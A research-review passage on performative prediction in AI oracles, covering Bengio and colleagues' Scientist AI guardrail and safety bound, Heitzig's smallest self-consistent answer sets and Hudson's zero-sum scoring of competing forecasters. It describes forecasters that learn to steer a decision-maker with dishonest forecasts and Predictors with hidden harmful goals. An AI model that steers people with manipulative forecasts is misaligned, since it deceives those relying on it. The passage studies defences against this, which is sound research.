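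This arrangement does not require the assumptions that the response is weak or continuous, because the developer does not rely on retraining to find a self-consistent forecast. Instead, the Predictor has to accurately predict how people would respond to answers that nobody has announced.

### What the safety bound covers

The Scaffold also contains a guardrail. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set amount, compared with giving no answer. (The log-odds of an event with probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its deployment would raise the log-odds of that harm above a limit despite the guardrail. Their theorem is

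probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × S.

When randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by their loss, S is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. The proof only adds up the groups, so the argument depends on whether C and S are small.

S is argued to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would require it to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10 to the power −20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence, which is doubtful for a neural network. One misconception about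 which replies are harmful could produce all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in a thousand at some level of loss had this misconception, S would be at least 0.001.

The argument for a small C is that no part of training rewards harmful consequences, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate C or S directly in practice. Experiments could refute the claim that S is small but could not establish it.

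The bound covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself, not misuse, errors caused by missing data, agents that developers build on top of the Predictor, or interactions among several Predictors. It also measures danger by the posterior's probabilities, which may be wrong. Important parts of the design are still only specifications. For example, the paper lists requirements for the step that turns raw text into labelled claims but gives no finished algorithm.

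### When the dataset is renewed

The dataset is fixed only for one training run. Bengio and colleagues allow a later run to use a larger dataset that includes the observed consequences of deployment. Each run can then meet their requirement even though the sequence of runs forms a feedback loop, as in repeated retraining.

The outcome of that loop depends on whether the new Predictor can detect the old one's influence. In the worked example with mean 1 + 1.2θ, knowing the slope of the response was enough to calculate the stable guess that retraining could not reach. A Predictor can infer that slope if the dataset records each deployed guess next to the mean that followed. If it records only the means, the new Predictor cannot distinguish the influenced data from outside evidence, and the loop diverges as before.

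The design favours good records, since the system's own outputs are variables in its model of the world. Bengio and colleagues also suggest adding small, deliberate experiments in which a forecast affects its outcome. Good records are much harder to keep for text. If someone picks up an idea from the system and repeats it a year later, the dataset shows only a person making a claim. A thousand such people look like a thousand sources, and a Predictor that treats them as independent makes the same mistake as the users in Qiu and colleagues' model of lock-in. The next posterior will then give the idea more weight, even though no training run rewarded the system for spreading it.

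A developer could also reintroduce selection between training runs. If she keeps whichever design had the best record after release, her choice depends on the consequences of the designs' predictions, even though no single run does. The requirement would therefore have to cover that choice too.

### Reporting a set instead of a number

Heitzig accepts that an oracle's answers influence people, and objects only to letting the oracle choose which answer to give. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate once announced, though 80% is unstable because announcing a slightly different figure would move the actual probability away from it. The question doesn't determine which of the three to give, so a capable system could learn to pick whichever best served its goals. Heitzig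 therefore wants the oracle to report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule.

It is not enough to require that the chance of success, once people have heard the set, lies within it. The sets {10%} and {90%} both pass this test and have no member in common, so there is no smallest set that passes. Heitzig's stronger requirement allows for readers who narrow the answer down. Let f(C) be the event's probability after the oracle reports the set C, and let f(∅) be the probability if it declines to answer. The set must satisfy

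C = {f(C′) : C′ is any part of C, including the empty set}.

A set C that solves this equation contains exactly the probabilities that can result when a reader adopts a narrower answer. Making C larger can only add to the right-hand side, so the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest solution, which the oracle reports. The theorem doesn't require continuity or a limit on the slope.

Under three conditions, the oracle's answer runs from the probability without an answer to the forecast that repeated refitting would reach from there. The oracle must report an interval, the response to single numbers must be continuous and never fall as the forecast rises, and the response to a range must stay within the responses to its individual values. Suppose the startup has a 40% chance if the oracle stays silent. With Heitzig's formula for the founder's response, refitting leads from 40% to 31%,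 23%, 17% and eventually 10%, so the oracle reports "10% to 40%".

In Heitzig's own calculation, vague answers unsettle the founder and pull her chance of success back towards 40%, which breaks the third condition. If the set doesn't have to be an interval, the smallest one covers 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%, but leaves out 80% and 90%. A more even-handed rule, which requires the set to include every self-consistent number, gives 10% to 90%. Announcing that range makes success about 41% likely.

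A set is useful if every value in it supports the same decision. An investor who requires at least a 50% chance can decide against investing when given "10% to 40%", but learns almost nothing from "10% to 90%". The smallest set covers the whole range from 0 to 1 only if no narrower set meets the requirement. This happens for intervals in the step example, because an interval containing any forecast up to one half must also contain 1, and an interval containing any higher forecast must also contain 0.

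With this rule, a small error in estimating what would happen without an answer can also change the report completely. Under the three conditions, the oracle reports "10% to 79%" if the startup's chance without an answer is 79%, but "81% to 90%" if it is 81%. The oracle must also predict the response to every set it might report. There are 5,151 intervals with whole percentages as endpoints, and an outcome can be observed only for the one it announces. Heitzig lists this estimation problem as open.

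He suggests that the Scientist AI's Scaffold could use his rule to break ties without discretion, although it is designed to release a single forecast. People would still have to choose between the smallest set and the even-handed one.

### Forecasters in competition

Hudson proposes a remedy for the earlier case in which a forecaster lies about action A so that the decision-maker picks B. Her method uses at least two forecasters and rewards each one with its own score minus the average score of the others.

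Success has a 50% chance under A and a 25% chance under B, as before. If both forecasters are honest and the decision-maker chooses B, both expect a logarithmic score of −0.56, so each is paid zero. If she chooses A, both expect −0.69 and are again paid zero, so neither gains from steering her. Suppose instead that both claim A has only a 20% chance. If one of them switches to the true 50%, and she goes by the more favourable forecast for each action, she will choose A. The honest forecaster would then expect to gain 0.22 at the other's expense, so the joint lie is not an equilibrium.

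Hudson's main theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, that the decision-maker can rank every possible forecast, and that she judges each action by its most favorable forecast. In every equilibrium, she takes the action she would choose if she knew the truth, and all forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for the other actions may be dishonest, because she doesn't take those actions and so there are no outcomes to check the forecasts against. Hudson also proves that no symmetric scoring rule outside this zero-sum family achieves the same result, so such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

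The theorem holds no matter how abruptly the decision depends on the forecasts, but it requires the listed actions to cover everything the decision-maker might do in response. If a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecast can still influence what he orders there. A more detailed list solves this, and Hudson shows that repeatedly halving the list preserves the incentives, so a million actions would take about 20 comparisons.

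Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which a random neural network set the true probabilities. He deliberately let the gradient pass through the forecasts' effect on the decision, so ordinary training rewarded forecasts for steering the decision. Ordinary training produced the most accurate forecasts for the chosen action, but accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy kept improving, as did the decision-maker's results.

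In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Zero-sum training with two different forecasts from the same model removed this behavior faster and more fully than blocking the gradient through the decision. When the two forecasts were identical, zero-sum training did no better than blocking the gradient.

The design can fail if the forecasters are not equally informed. Suppose one forecaster is uninformed and gives 50% for every action, and the decision-maker averages the two forecasts. The informed forecaster can falsely report 20% for A and truthfully report 25% for B, which leads her to choose B. Its expected score is then 0.13, compared with zero if it reports honestly. Hudson does not resolve the case of unequal information. The design also suits a single decision-maker better than a public forecast, where thousands of people respond with their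 own decisions.

### What an honest answer does to its readers

A predictor can influence an event without being dishonest, as when the event's chance rises from 10% to 90% once somebody publishes any forecast of it. The predictor has nothing to gain by steering the outcome, because 90% is the only published forecast that can be accurate. The designs still give different answers for this event.

| Design | Answer |
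|---|---|
| Stop-gradient training on published forecasts | 90% |
| Counterfactual oracle | 10% |
| Scientist AI | 90%, or no answer if the guardrail counts the event as a harm |
| Smallest self-consistent interval | 10% to 90% |
| Joint scoring, with publication as the action | 90% if published, 10% if not |

Publishing any of these answers makes the event 90% likely. The guardrail can prevent this because publication would raise the event's log-odds by 4.4, but it can do so only by withholding the answer, and only if the designers have named the event as a harm. Joint scoring shows a decision-maker the effect in advance and lets her decide whether to publish.

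Heitzig does not consider this influence a defect, because people consult an oracle to be informed, and therefore influenced, by what it tells them. Treutlein and Hudson are more cautious and consider oracles safest when they predict only things they cannot influence, which would rule out public forecasts of bank runs.
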